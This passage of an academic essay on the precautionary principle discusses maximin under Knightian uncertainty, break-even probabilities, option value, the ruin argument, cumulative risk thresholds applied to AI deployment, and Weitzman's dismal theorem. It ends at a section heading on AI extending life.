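In his 2024 article on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein examines four objections to the Rawls–Gardiner argument, from the one he considers weakest to the one he considers strongest. He rejects two and concedes much to the other two.

Sunstein first considers the objection that the argument is trivial. People should obviously pay $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. They also don't need a principle to choose between two options with equally wonderful best outcomes if one would at worst make two people's lives slightly less wonderful and the other would at worst make everyone's life horrible. Real disputes are seldom this easy. Very aggressive emissions cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty, and removing the worst pandemic risks might mean keeping everyone at home indefinitely. Sunstein says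 that maximin could apply in such cases only if people abandoned Rawls's second condition, and he doubts that they should.

Gardiner had replied to an earlier version of this objection. He asks readers to suppose that the world could rule out catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by slowing the accumulation of pure luxuries by two years. The luxuries might be worth an enormous sum, but people could still care little about them compared with what they had secured. The second condition is about how much the gains matter, so a large cost in dollars doesn't automatically violate it. He concedes that working out what matters enough would be a substantial project in ethics.

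Steigleder and colleagues doubt that climate policy resembles this example. Many people alive today already live in desperate conditions. Nobody knows in enough detail what a fully decarbonised energy system, including shipping and aviation, would look like or how to build one in time. A government that adopts ambitious measures may lose power to one that does nothing, or may drive polluting industries abroad. The measures may also carry catastrophic risks. Steigleder and colleagues conclude that climate ethics should give up the argument from catastrophe altogether.

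The conclusion goes further than their evidence. They have good reason to deny that decarbonisation takes away only luxuries, but a possible catastrophe is still a reason to accept some serious losses. Governments can also influence whether the second condition holds. If a government pays for wind farms by taxing private jets instead of doubling poor people's heating bills, people lose luxuries rather than things they care about very much.

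Economists made the second objection to Rawls soon after his book appeared. They said that people would follow maximin only if they were infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin requires choosing the second, which hardly anyone would want. People with finite risk aversion wouldn't always follow maximin, because they would accept the risk of the terrible outcome if its probability were small enough.

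Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong about pure Knightian uncertainty. The example is persuasive because it includes probabilities, which the choosers in Rawls's situation lack by definition. But he accepts that the objection can work if people know a range. If they know that p is between 0.02% and 0.05%, unprotected deployment in the three-option example has an expected value of at least 94.9 units, yet under maximin the society must still forgo the technology.

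The third objection is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist, because people's choices already imply probabilities. Expected utility theorists hold this view, which the economist Milton Friedman took from the statistician L. J. Savage. Sunstein agrees that choices can reveal such numbers, but says that this shows very little. An observer could infer probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the true risks. Elster made the same point about people. A political scientist, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it would be foolish to base a decision on it.

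Sunstein also asks readers to imagine an urn containing 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. They win $1,000 by drawing a blue ball and lose $1,000 by drawing a green one. Nothing favours either colour, so many people would reasonably treat the chances as even. The Norway case is a better example because it has no such symmetry.

Sunstein's reply shows that a probability inferred from someone's choices may have no good evidence behind it, but not that the person would do better to ignore it. A follower of Savage can say that people who have to act must use whatever degrees of belief they have, and that maximin itself requires acting as though the worst case deserved all the weight. Knightian uncertainty therefore makes maximin permissible at most. Sunstein seems to agree, since he says only that nobody has ruled it out as a rational rule.

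He takes most seriously the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often use past frequencies, update their estimates as evidence comes in, or at least say that the risk is between 1% and 5%. He largely accepts this, which confines Gardiner's argument to unusual cases. But he thinks such cases do arise, for instance early in a pandemic or when a technology is new, and that people face some now.

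### How much worse, and at what cost

Sunstein thinks maximin can be ruinous even where uncertainty is real. He imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards with catastrophic outcomes and unknown probabilities. It faces just as many others that are bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities from 1% to 90%. It can remove any hazard, but only at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will spend everything on the catastrophic hazards, and it may run out of money before it deals with an extremely bad hazard that has a 90% chance of occurring.

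Maximin can also fail to guide spending on the catastrophic hazards themselves. Suppose a society faces ten hazards, any one of which would end civilisation, and can afford to remove only nine. The worst case is still the end of civilisation, so maximin ranks removing nine no higher than removing none.

Sunstein proposes that before following maximin, regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what they would lose by avoiding it. He compares an option that yields 10 at best and −5 at worst with one that yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin selects the first. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor inconvenience, the second looks better, but if it is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive. Maximin would also ban a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and a net loss of $10 million at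 worst, although most governments could easily bear the loss.

Sunstein calls this a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. Unlike maximin, it requires knowing roughly how much better or worse each outcome is. The analysis amounts to estimating a break-even probability. Suppose a precaution makes the outcome worse by G if things would have gone well, and better by L if they would have gone badly. Taking the precaution has the higher expected value when the probability of things going badly without it is greater than G/(G + L).

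| Precaution | Benefit forgone (G) | Loss avoided (L) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 10 or −5 over 15 or −6 | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Ban the $2 billion technology | $2 billion | $10 million | 99.5% |
| Add safeguards to deployment | 20 | 9,000 | 0.22% |
| Forgo the technology instead of using safeguards | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |

The first row assumes that the same circumstances produce the bad outcome of both options. In the first two rows, the precaution is probably a mistake unless disaster is nearly certain, and a regulator can see this without estimating the probability of disaster. In the last two, the answer is less obvious, and someone has to judge whether that probability is higher than the figure in the final column.

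Sunstein admits that no simple rule covers the hardest cases and that decision theory can't replace judgment there. Waiting to learn more is sometimes the best choice, since research can turn uncertainty into risk, but delay can also lead to many deaths, as it can in a pandemic. When people face a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if people end up taking too many precautions. He names pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence as possible cases.

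That is surprising coming from Sunstein, who complains that advocates of precaution overlook its downsides. In the same article, he does tell regulators to consider the best cases as well, because a technology they restrict might have brought extraordinary benefits. His conclusion is easiest to accept when the precautions are expensive but safe. If they might themselves cause a catastrophe, as in Manson's argument, taking too many could be as serious a mistake as taking too few.

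### Precaution when people do care about the gains

Rawls's second condition allows Gardiner to argue for precaution without estimating p. If people care very little for the gains they give up, G is close to zero, and so is the break-even probability. Any realistic threat is then likely enough to justify precaution. As G rises, so does the break-even probability, and at some point people have to judge whether the threat is likely enough to justify the sacrifice.

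They can therefore relax the second condition if they are stricter about which threats count as realistic. Suppose officials count a threat as realistic only if they are confident that its probability is at least one in a thousand. Expected-value reasoning can then justify a precaution that costs up to about a thousandth of the loss it avoids. The safeguards in the three-option example exceed this limit, because they cost 20 units to avoid a loss of 9,000, or 1/450 of the loss. The risk-averse society described earlier could still justify them, since its break-even probability was only about 0.04%.

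*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) also argues that aversion to risk is a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to ambiguity, the dislike of unknown probabilities. It describes versions of the principle that give the worst case more weight than expected value does but still count other outcomes. The argument therefore depends less on probabilities being completely unknown, which Sunstein considers rare. But a society that gives other outcomes some weight can still find the gains too large to give up.

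Some defenders would keep the argument independent of probability by holding that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain outweighs them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reading of the second condition to Jonathan Aldred. Sunstein's examples of expensive precautions would then pose no difficulty. However, Aldred's reading has the same weakness as Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity, because even a small realistic chance of catastrophe would outweigh a cure for malaria.

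The gains may also not count because they go to people other than those at risk. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss an argument by the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur that a serious harm is morally unacceptable if the people exposed to it have not freely consented to the risk. It may be permissible to play Russian roulette with your own head, but it is not permissible with a stranger's, even if the chance of killing them is one in many millions. Shue similarly objects that weak climate policy benefits people now by endangering their descendants.

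The point about consent is important, but if probability made no difference, it would also rule out driving to work, which exposes strangers to a small risk of death without their consent. Most people accept this risk because it is low and everyone benefits from a society in which people can travel. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar allow for such reasons by treating precaution as a political obligation that holds unless it conflicts with another one. The lack of consent is better understood as a reason to demand much larger gains, or gains for the people at risk, before imposing a danger on them.

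A more practical way to relax the condition is to set a floor. Society first excludes any option with a realistic chance of an unacceptable outcome, then chooses among the rest by whatever else it cares about. Sunstein finds this plausible for precaution and cites research by Frohlich and Oppenheimer on how people want income to be shared. Most participants preferred the highest average income that left nobody below a decent minimum. They rejected both maximising the average without a floor and maximising the income of the worst off.

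In the three-option example, a floor that rules out a loss of 10,000 but not a loss of 1,000 excludes only unprotected deployment, as Jonas's ban does. The society can then use safeguards and keep most of the benefit, even if it values that benefit highly. It still has to choose between safeguards and forgoing without knowing p, but a mistake would not take it below the floor. Like the ban, the floor is hard to apply when safeguards only make the larger loss less likely. When every option has a realistic chance of falling below the floor, people have to ask which is least likely to do so.

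## Irreversible harm and risks that add up over many decisions

The three-option example describes a single decision. Societies can often delay a decision until they know more, and they usually face another risky one soon afterwards. People have argued for precaution on both grounds, because waiting has some value if a loss would be permanent, and risks that are small individually can be large together.

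### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Strictly speaking, every event is irreversible because nobody can change the past, but writers on precaution use the word in three narrower senses.

Irreversible harm is a loss that nobody can undo, such as the death of a person or the extinction of a species. Whether a loss is irreversible is separate from how serious it is. Burning a child's drawing is irreversible, but a ten-year recession does far more harm even though it eventually ends.

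The second is a loss that prevents all later choices. Human extinction is the clearest case, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

The third is a sunk cost, meaning money or effort the spender can't recover. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, mentions fishing fleets, which economists often use as an example of equipment with only one use.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

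In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why a permanent loss can justify delay. Arrow and Fisher considered a tract of wilderness that people could develop but never restore. If people may later learn how much the wilderness is worth to them, preserving it for now has extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. According to the OECD, this value depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more.

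Suppose the three-option example has two periods and p is 5%. Nobody can undo deployment, but a year of research would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous. Waiting that year would forgo 40 units of benefit if the technology is safe.

| Choice now | If safe (95%) | If dangerous (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with safeguards | +80 | −1,000 | 26 |
| Forgo for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
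| Wait a year, then decide | +60 | 0 | 57 |

If a society waits and learns that the technology is safe, it can deploy it without safeguards and collect 60 of the original 100 units. If the research shows that the technology is dangerous, the society doesn't deploy it and loses nothing. Waiting would be worth nothing without the research, because after a year the society would still face a 5% risk and would have less to gain.

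The research therefore raises the value of waiting from 0 to 57, which is the option value as Arrow and Fisher measured it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar idea for business investment. Their approach compares waiting with acting at once, so in this example it gives 57 − 26, or 31. Fisher (1997) examined how the two ideas are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

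When p is 5%, waiting beats immediate deployment with safeguards only if the delay reduces the expected value by less than about 73 units. If p were 0.1%, deploying at once without safeguards would be worth 89.9 and waiting only 59.9. Waiting for research also makes sense only if the research could change the decision and people can do it without deploying the technology. Where only use will reveal the danger, people may learn more from a small trial they can stop than from a moratorium.

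Arrow and Fisher's case for delay is expected-value reasoning. They assumed a risk-neutral decision-maker, so their argument doesn't depend on fear of the worst outcome. An analyst who compares only deploying now with never deploying has left out the option to delay.

Sunstein built his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this idea. When officials face an irreversible loss and are unsure how likely it is or when it would come, he thinks they should sacrifice something to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later. Unlike his principle for catastrophes, this one applies to losses of any size, although a small loss justifies only a small sacrifice. It supports temporary restraint and research much more strongly than a permanent ban.

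Officials can sometimes apply the principle without a precise value for p. In the example, they need only be confident that p is above about 2%, because waiting then has the highest expected value. This holds even when p is above 7.4%, where forgoing the technology was previously best.

### When precautions are irreversible too

Precautions can also cause irreversible losses. A power company that fits expensive filters can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, so it has a reason to delay installing them. Saphores and Carr modelled this decision for pollutants that build up over time. When uncertainty about the environment is small, they found no simple rule in favour of early action, because lasting pollution is a reason to act now and sunk investment is a reason to delay. When uncertainty is large enough, they found that it is better to cut emissions immediately.

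The safeguards in the three-option example show why the two kinds of irreversibility don't simply cancel out. If the safeguards are equipment with no other use, nobody can recover the 20 units they cost, but they are still a better choice than unprotected deployment whenever p is above the 0.22% break-even point. Decision-makers still have to compare the size and likelihood of the possible losses under each option, even when some of those losses are irreversible.

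Precautions can cause irreversible losses as well as waste money. If a regulator delays a malaria vaccine for two years, the deaths of children in the meantime are as irreversible as the extinction of a species. A long ban may also be hard to reverse, because engineers move to other work and firms close. Sunstein recognises that his principle can therefore count against precaution as well as for it. It favours whichever option leaves more choices open, which may be the new technology.

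### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make a more radical argument about losses that end all later choices. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, they borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance. A gambler who has lost everything can't keep betting, even if he would have won later. They argue that people should not take any action suspected of risking ruin on a global scale unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and that its proponents should have to prove this. They leave other risks to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

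The argument begins with a risk that is taken repeatedly. If the risk of ruin is r each year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Risk of ruin each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

If people repeatedly take the same risk of ruin, their chance of survival falls towards zero. Taleb and colleagues add that whatever makes one such risk seem reasonable will make the next seem reasonable too. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as though ruin were inevitable.

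A repeated risk of ruin also makes averages misleading. Suppose each round of a game has a 99% chance of increasing a player's wealth by 5% and a 1% chance of taking everything. If a thousand people each play once, their total wealth will grow by about 4%, and about ten of them will be ruined. If one person plays 100 rounds, she has a 37% chance of ending with about 130 times her original wealth and a 63% chance of ending with nothing. Her expected wealth is 48 times what she started with, but only because the average includes the cases in which she becomes very rich. A thousand players could protect one another by agreeing to share their winnings, but humanity is like the single player and has no one to share the risk with.

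This is a good objection to anyone who looks only at average wealth, but not to expected utility, since a player who badly wants to avoid destitution can give it a very low utility and refuse to play. Taleb and colleagues therefore also need to claim that no finite utility is low enough for ruin. They measure harm by the amount of destruction and how long it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so they count it as infinite, while the possible gains are finite. Any chance of ruin above zero then outweighs every benefit.

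The loss from extinction may be vast but finite, because humanity would not have lasted forever anyway. If ruin does count as an infinite loss, then a technology that prevents it, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, brings an infinite gain. Comparing expected values then gives no reason to prefer any option, as in Pascal's wager when rival gods each offer an infinite reward.

Repeated risks make eventual ruin certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year from natural causes, it would have a 90% chance of surviving a century. A new technology that carried a one-time 1% risk of extinction but then cut the yearly risk to 0.01% would raise that chance to 98%. A society that refused every avoidable risk of ruin would reject the technology and be more likely to die out as a result.

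Taleb and colleagues would doubt that the technology lowers the later risk. They think that adding something to a complex system to ward off a threat is almost guaranteed to have unforeseen consequences, and that removing the source of the threat is usually wiser. That is sensible advice about global warming, where people can burn less coal, but it doesn't help with an asteroid, which isn't caused by anything people do.

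They argue more convincingly that doubts about climate models are a reason for more precaution, though people who have such doubts often treat them as a reason to do less. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 6 degrees of warming would be ruinous, the best estimate is 3 degrees, and forecast errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the error is 1 degree, the chance of ruin is about 0.1%. If doubts about the models raise it to 1.5 degrees, the chance rises to about 2.3%. The higher chance of unusually mild warming doesn't make up for this, since a society can't recover from extinction. The argument assumes that the doubts don't change the best estimate. Someone with a specific reason to think the models exaggerate warming would lower that estimate too.

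### Telling systemic ruin from local harm

A rule this strict would forbid almost everything if it covered every conceivable disaster. Taleb and colleagues limit it to systemic harm, meaning harm that can spread until it affects the whole system. A pedestrian who steps in front of a car may die, but her death doesn't cause others to die in the same way. They ask whether the harm could spread and whether a single event could account for most of the total harm. Heart attacks fail the second test because no single day could account for most of a year's deaths. Pandemics and financial crises can spread, and one of them can do more damage than all the smaller ones combined.

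Officials can apply these tests without estimating the probability of disaster, but they need to know how closely the parts of a system are connected and whether any barrier would stop the damage. Taleb and colleagues think that small amounts of nuclear power don't pose a systemic risk, because a meltdown does local damage that engineers have studied at length. They would invoke precaution only if nuclear power were used on a large enough scale for its harm to become systemic. They also exempt vaccination and limited use of antibiotics.

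Taleb and colleagues object mainly to genetically modified crops. Modified plants can crossbreed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers also grow the same modified varieties over huge areas, and in 2014 these supplied almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. Taleb and colleagues argue that in traditional breeding a harmful variety dies out locally before it spreads, whereas companies spread an engineered one before anyone has tested it over generations.

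Modified crops can spread widely, but that doesn't show they can cause ruin. A gene for herbicide resistance might spread to every field on earth and do no harm beyond making weeds harder to kill. To show a risk of ruin, someone has to describe a harm that would spread with the gene and that farmers couldn't contain by planting something else. Taleb and colleagues mention possible toxic effects and the loss of harvests, and they use the Irish potato famine to illustrate the danger of growing one variety everywhere. But the potatoes in that famine came from ordinary breeding, so the example supports planting more varieties, modified or not, much more than it supports severe limits on genetic engineering.

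Critics of precaution often note that people have eaten modified crops for decades without disaster. Taleb and colleagues rightly reply that such a record proves little about rare events. A technology with a 1% yearly chance of causing ruin would still have about a 74% chance of getting through its first thirty years. But they also rely on a record when they argue that natural variation is safe because life has survived trillions of natural changes. That record is much longer, but we could only ever observe one in which life survived.

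Some who make the ruin argument against modified crops call the claim that these crops could prevent famine a deceitful strategy, and compare it to urging the poor to play Russian roulette. They say better farm policy would feed more people, and health workers can supply vitamin A without golden rice, a variety engineered to provide it. These are good reasons to compare the alternatives. But if the alternatives don't reach the children who need them, those children go without vitamin A, and the ruin argument gives that loss no weight against even a slight suspicion of systemic harm.

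The argument has had some influence in court. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, an article on Rupert Read's website, describes a Philippine Supreme Court decision as the first against genetically modified crops to rely decisively on the precautionary principle. Scientists in the Philippines and America called the ruling anti-science. The court set it aside in 2016 because the disputed field trials had already ended.

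Genetically modified crops therefore seem a poor case for this test. An engineered virus that passes easily between people would meet it much more clearly, because what spreads is itself harmful.

### Many decisions below the threshold

The ruin argument applies to any genuine risk, however small. Most defenders of precaution are less strict and want to allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* explains that they then seem to need either a rule that ignores small differences in catastrophic risk or a *de minimis* threshold, below which a risk is ignored. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, describes such thresholds as widespread in the United States, where agencies have used a threshold of a one-in-a-million added risk of cancer for each person exposed.

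Such rules have a problem when decisions come in a series. Suppose a society forbids anything with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and it faces a hundred decisions that each add an independent risk of 0.1%. The rule allows each decision, but together they carry a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, and the total passes 1% at the eleventh decision.

Thoma (2022), in *Time for caution*, argues that risks serious and likely enough to call for precaution typically build up over time, as when a country keeps burning coal. A principle applied to each decision separately will never stop such a process. She concludes that a precautionary principle can do what its supporters want only if it constrains a person's choices over time, and that the usual formulations need more structure to do this. Those formulations don't state which decisions to consider together, or over what period.

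Thoma argues that applying the principle to the whole series has its own problems, one of which is that the thresholds are vague. Few people could say whether the acceptable limit is 1% or 1.1%, so a government that agrees it must stop somewhere can always reason that one more decision makes no difference, and put off stopping year after year.

The other problem is how to count risks that are already past. Suppose the society has made ten of its hundred decisions and no catastrophe has followed. If it counts the risks it has survived, its allowance is almost used up, and it must refuse an eleventh decision that is no more dangerous than the first. That seems odd, since the earlier risks have already passed without harm. But if it ignores past risks and looks only at the next ten decisions, their combined risk is always just under 1%. It can then keep approving ten at a time until it has made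 all hundred.

How much the past matters depends on the kind of risk. Once a player survives a round of Russian roulette, that round can no longer hurt her. But carbon dioxide from coal burned last year is still in the air and makes burning coal this year more dangerous. Even a government that cares only about the future should count past decisions whose effects continue. Risks that are over still matter, because a society that ignores them in each new decision will end up following a policy it would have rejected at the start.

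A similar problem arises when decisions are split among several decision-makers. Hansson warned that decisions that are cautious locally can together be incautious globally. If each town on a river builds a wall against the worst flood it can imagine, without considering the combined effect, the walls may push enough water downstream to flood a city.

### One deployment or all of them

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) applies Thoma's argument to artificial intelligence. Each new system adds very little to the chance of human extinction and may improve medicine or public services. Vredenburgh thinks the precautionary principle will probably require officials to go ahead if they judge each system alone, but will probably recommend caution if they consider all the decisions to build and deploy advanced systems together. The principle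 doesn't specify which approach is correct, and officials can't look for a policy recommended under both, because the recommendations conflict.

The principle permits each deployment but doesn't require it, since a rule against serious risks doesn't oblige anyone to pursue benefits. But officials who want the benefits will usually go ahead. Vredenburgh expects the choice of scope to depend on culture and on how far ahead politicians look, and the response to climate change makes her pessimistic.

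Vredenburgh thinks the problem is clearest for what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative risks. These build up as AI spreads through connected institutions and gradually weakens them, until a shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to banking before a financial crisis. Banks held less cash in reserve, but those that ran short could still borrow from others, so their difficulties didn't lead to stricter rules. After the crisis, central banks began testing how banks would cope with sudden shocks. She suggests that governments need similar tests for the effects of AI, because watching for accidents may reveal nothing until the system is already fragile.

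In a reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point about politics and add that a ban in Europe would do little if the United States and China carried on. But they think the principle, ideally applied, would still require a ban at some stage, partly because today's decisions affect later ones. Each year of development builds AI further into society and makes it harder to stop, so officials should count this effect as part of the present risk.

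The size of that effect matters. Suppose the first of the hundred decisions makes each of the other ninety-nine ten percentage points more likely. Its total added risk is then just over 1%, enough to cross the threshold, although its direct risk is only 0.1%. If the other ninety-nine would happen anyway, the first adds only its own 0.1%. The reply is therefore strongest for early decisions that make many others more likely, and weakest for a small company doing what larger ones have already done.

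Cappelen and colleagues also say that the rising total must cross the permitted level at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when. This answers whether the series violates the principle, but it doesn't help an official decide which year to stop, which was Thoma's worry about vague thresholds. Officials could avoid this problem by fixing a limit in advance. Martimort and Guillouet, in *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, model precaution as a cap that a decision-maker can't adjust for a set period. Such a cap prevents gradual drift, but it also prevents officials from using what they learn in the meantime, so it gives up some of the option value that waiting was supposed to protect.

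### Whether expected value escapes the problem

Expected-value reasoning has no threshold below which a risk is ignored. If a catastrophe is a loss of 10,000 units, each added risk of 0.1% brings an expected loss of about 10. If each of the hundred decisions has a benefit of 5, even the first has a negative expected value. So does the whole series, which has benefits of 500 and an expected loss of about 950. If each decision has a benefit of 15, both the single decision and the series have a positive expected value. Because a society can suffer the catastrophe only once, the expected loss from the series is slightly less than a hundred times the loss from one decision, so the two calculations can disagree only in close cases.

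Expected-value reasoning has a real advantage here over a rule with a threshold, but it depends on someone estimating each added risk correctly. People who round each of a hundred small risks down to zero make the same mistake as a society that ignores any risk below 1%. With accumulative risks, the added danger may actually be close to zero for the first fifty decisions and large for the fifty-first. An analyst must then compare whole plans, including what the early decisions make likely later, which expected-value reasoning allows but does not require.

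It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose a hundred companies each make one of the decisions, gain 5 units and would bear a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe. Each company's expected loss from its own decision is only 0.1 units, so even a company that calculates perfectly has good reason to go ahead and impose the risk. Together the companies produce the same series of decisions that was bad for society overall. Only someone who counts everyone's losses, such as a regulator, would conclude that the decisions should not go ahead.

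Even a regulator who counts every risk may still approve a path to near-certain ruin by relying on expected value. Suppose the loss of humanity is valued at 10,000 units, and each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it, which gives an expected cost of 10. If each decision also brings 15 units of benefit, expected-value reasoning favours continuing for as long as there are decisions to make. After 5,000 of them, the chance of having survived is less than 1%. Anyone who finds that unacceptable must either say that 10,000 is far too small a figure for the loss of humanity, or agree with Taleb and colleagues that no finite figure is large enough.

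## How expected-value reasoning treats catastrophe

Expected-value reasoning could justify a path to near-certain ruin in the last example because the loss of humanity counted for only 10,000 units. With a larger figure, the same reasoning becomes very cautious, because a loss a thousand times as large carries the same weight at a thousandth of the probability. Suppose unprotected deployment in the three-option example risks a loss of 10 million, with the rest of the table unchanged. Safeguards are then the better choice whenever p is above about one in 500,000.

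Economists often base the value of a life on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American government agencies value a life at about that much. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. The economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that this is more than a year's output per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. He adds that the payment protects the rest of a person's life, so if the danger is ten or twenty years away, people might spread the payment out at 5% to 10% of income a year. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

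The $100,000 figure is a rough guide, because people who would pay $1,000 to remove a tiny risk may not have a hundred times as much to spend on removing a larger one. But even though it leaves out future generations, it is large enough to justify expensive precautions.

Risk aversion usually strengthens the case for precaution. Economists often measure it by γ (gamma), which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and halving a person's consumption hurts her twice as much as doubling it would help. A society with a high γ will therefore give up a lot of possible wealth to avoid becoming much poorer.

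### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, whose fire insurance example appeared earlier, argued that this kind of risk aversion can make the expected loss from climate change infinite. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, called the result a dismal theorem. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists have limited evidence about how far the climate will warm, and they must use the same evidence to judge how wrong their estimates could be. This gives their forecasts a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they become more extreme. Further evidence does not remove the fat tail.
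2. As consumption falls towards zero, marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, rises without limit.
3. To find out what a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth today, an economist multiplies the marginal utility in each possible future by its probability and adds up the results.
4. If the tail is fat enough, marginal utility rises faster than probability falls. The sum then grows forever, and there is no limit to what society should pay for the guarantee.

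The made-up numbers below show the difference between a thin tail and a fat one. Consumption might halve once, twice or many times. Because γ is 2, each halving quadruples marginal utility. Each outcome's contribution to expected marginal utility is its marginal utility multiplied by its probability.

| Times consumption halves | Marginal utility | Thin-tailed probability | Contribution | Fat-tailed probability | Contribution |
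|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 in 10 | 0.4 | 1 in 10 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 in 160 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1 in 10²⁵ | almost 0 | 1 in 6,250 | 0.16 |
| 10 | about 1 million | far smaller | almost 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | far smaller | almost 0 | 1 in 1.6 million | 687,000 |

An analyst can ignore everything after the first two rows for the thin tail. The fat tail's early rows also look harmless, but its contributions eventually start to grow and keep growing, so the total depends largely on where the analyst stops adding. The total is about 0.8 after five halvings, 18 after ten, and about a million after twenty.

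The sum has a natural stopping point. Consumption per person in the United States is about $56,000 a year. After ten halvings it would be $55, and after twenty, 5 cents. Nobody could live on that, so in the rows that make the sum infinite, everyone is already dead. Death is a terrible loss, but further halvings in the calculation don't make it a trillion times worse. If the analyst gives extinction a large but finite value, the sum is finite too.

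William Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the first models of climate policy, replied mainly that the theorem's conditions are restrictive and that many uncertain situations do not meet them (Nordhaus 2009, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*). In a later draft, Nordhaus (2010) explained that a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if there is also no limit to how bad things can get for society. He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions.

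Weitzman answered Nordhaus within months, in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the technicalities. Those ideas seem to be the right basis for defending it. The infinite sum depends on an assumption about utility that makes little sense near zero consumption, but a finite sum can still depend mostly on unlikely disasters. In the example, stopping at ten halvings gives a total more than twenty times as large as stopping at five.

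An economist will miss this by assuming a thin tail out of habit, or by assuming that damage rises with the square of the temperature, as climate economists usually did. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, Weitzman tried other assumptions to see how far these two might mislead, and treated limits on greenhouse gases as insurance against very high temperatures. A finite loss can justify an insurance premium, but the buyer needs to know roughly how large and how likely the loss is, and the evidence on extreme warming is often too limited for even a rough estimate.

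### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Jones avoids the infinite sum in his models of artificial intelligence by giving death a fixed value. He counts extinction only as the loss of the rest of each person's life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses how many years to use it, and if people survive, they keep the higher consumption permanently.

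The best choice is to continue until

v(c) = g/δ

where g is the growth from a year of use, δ is the risk of extinction from that year, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and he takes consumption to be about $40,000. The first year of AI then costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and gains 10%, so it is worth the risk. If δ is 2% instead, the cost is 12% and society should never start.

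When δ is 1%, people become richer as they use the AI and value their lives more. They should stop when v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ.

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The first two rows differ because γ determines how much utility a person can gain by getting richer. That gain has no limit if γ is 1, but if γ is 2, utility has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures the average American has already reached six sevenths of it. The value of the life at stake today is the same in every row, so risk aversion in this model works mainly by reducing the utility gained from getting richer.

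The same reasoning implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. If γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption instead of 6. For her, even a 2% risk is only as bad as losing 5% of her consumption, so she would accept a gamble that the average American should refuse.

### What changes when AI extends life

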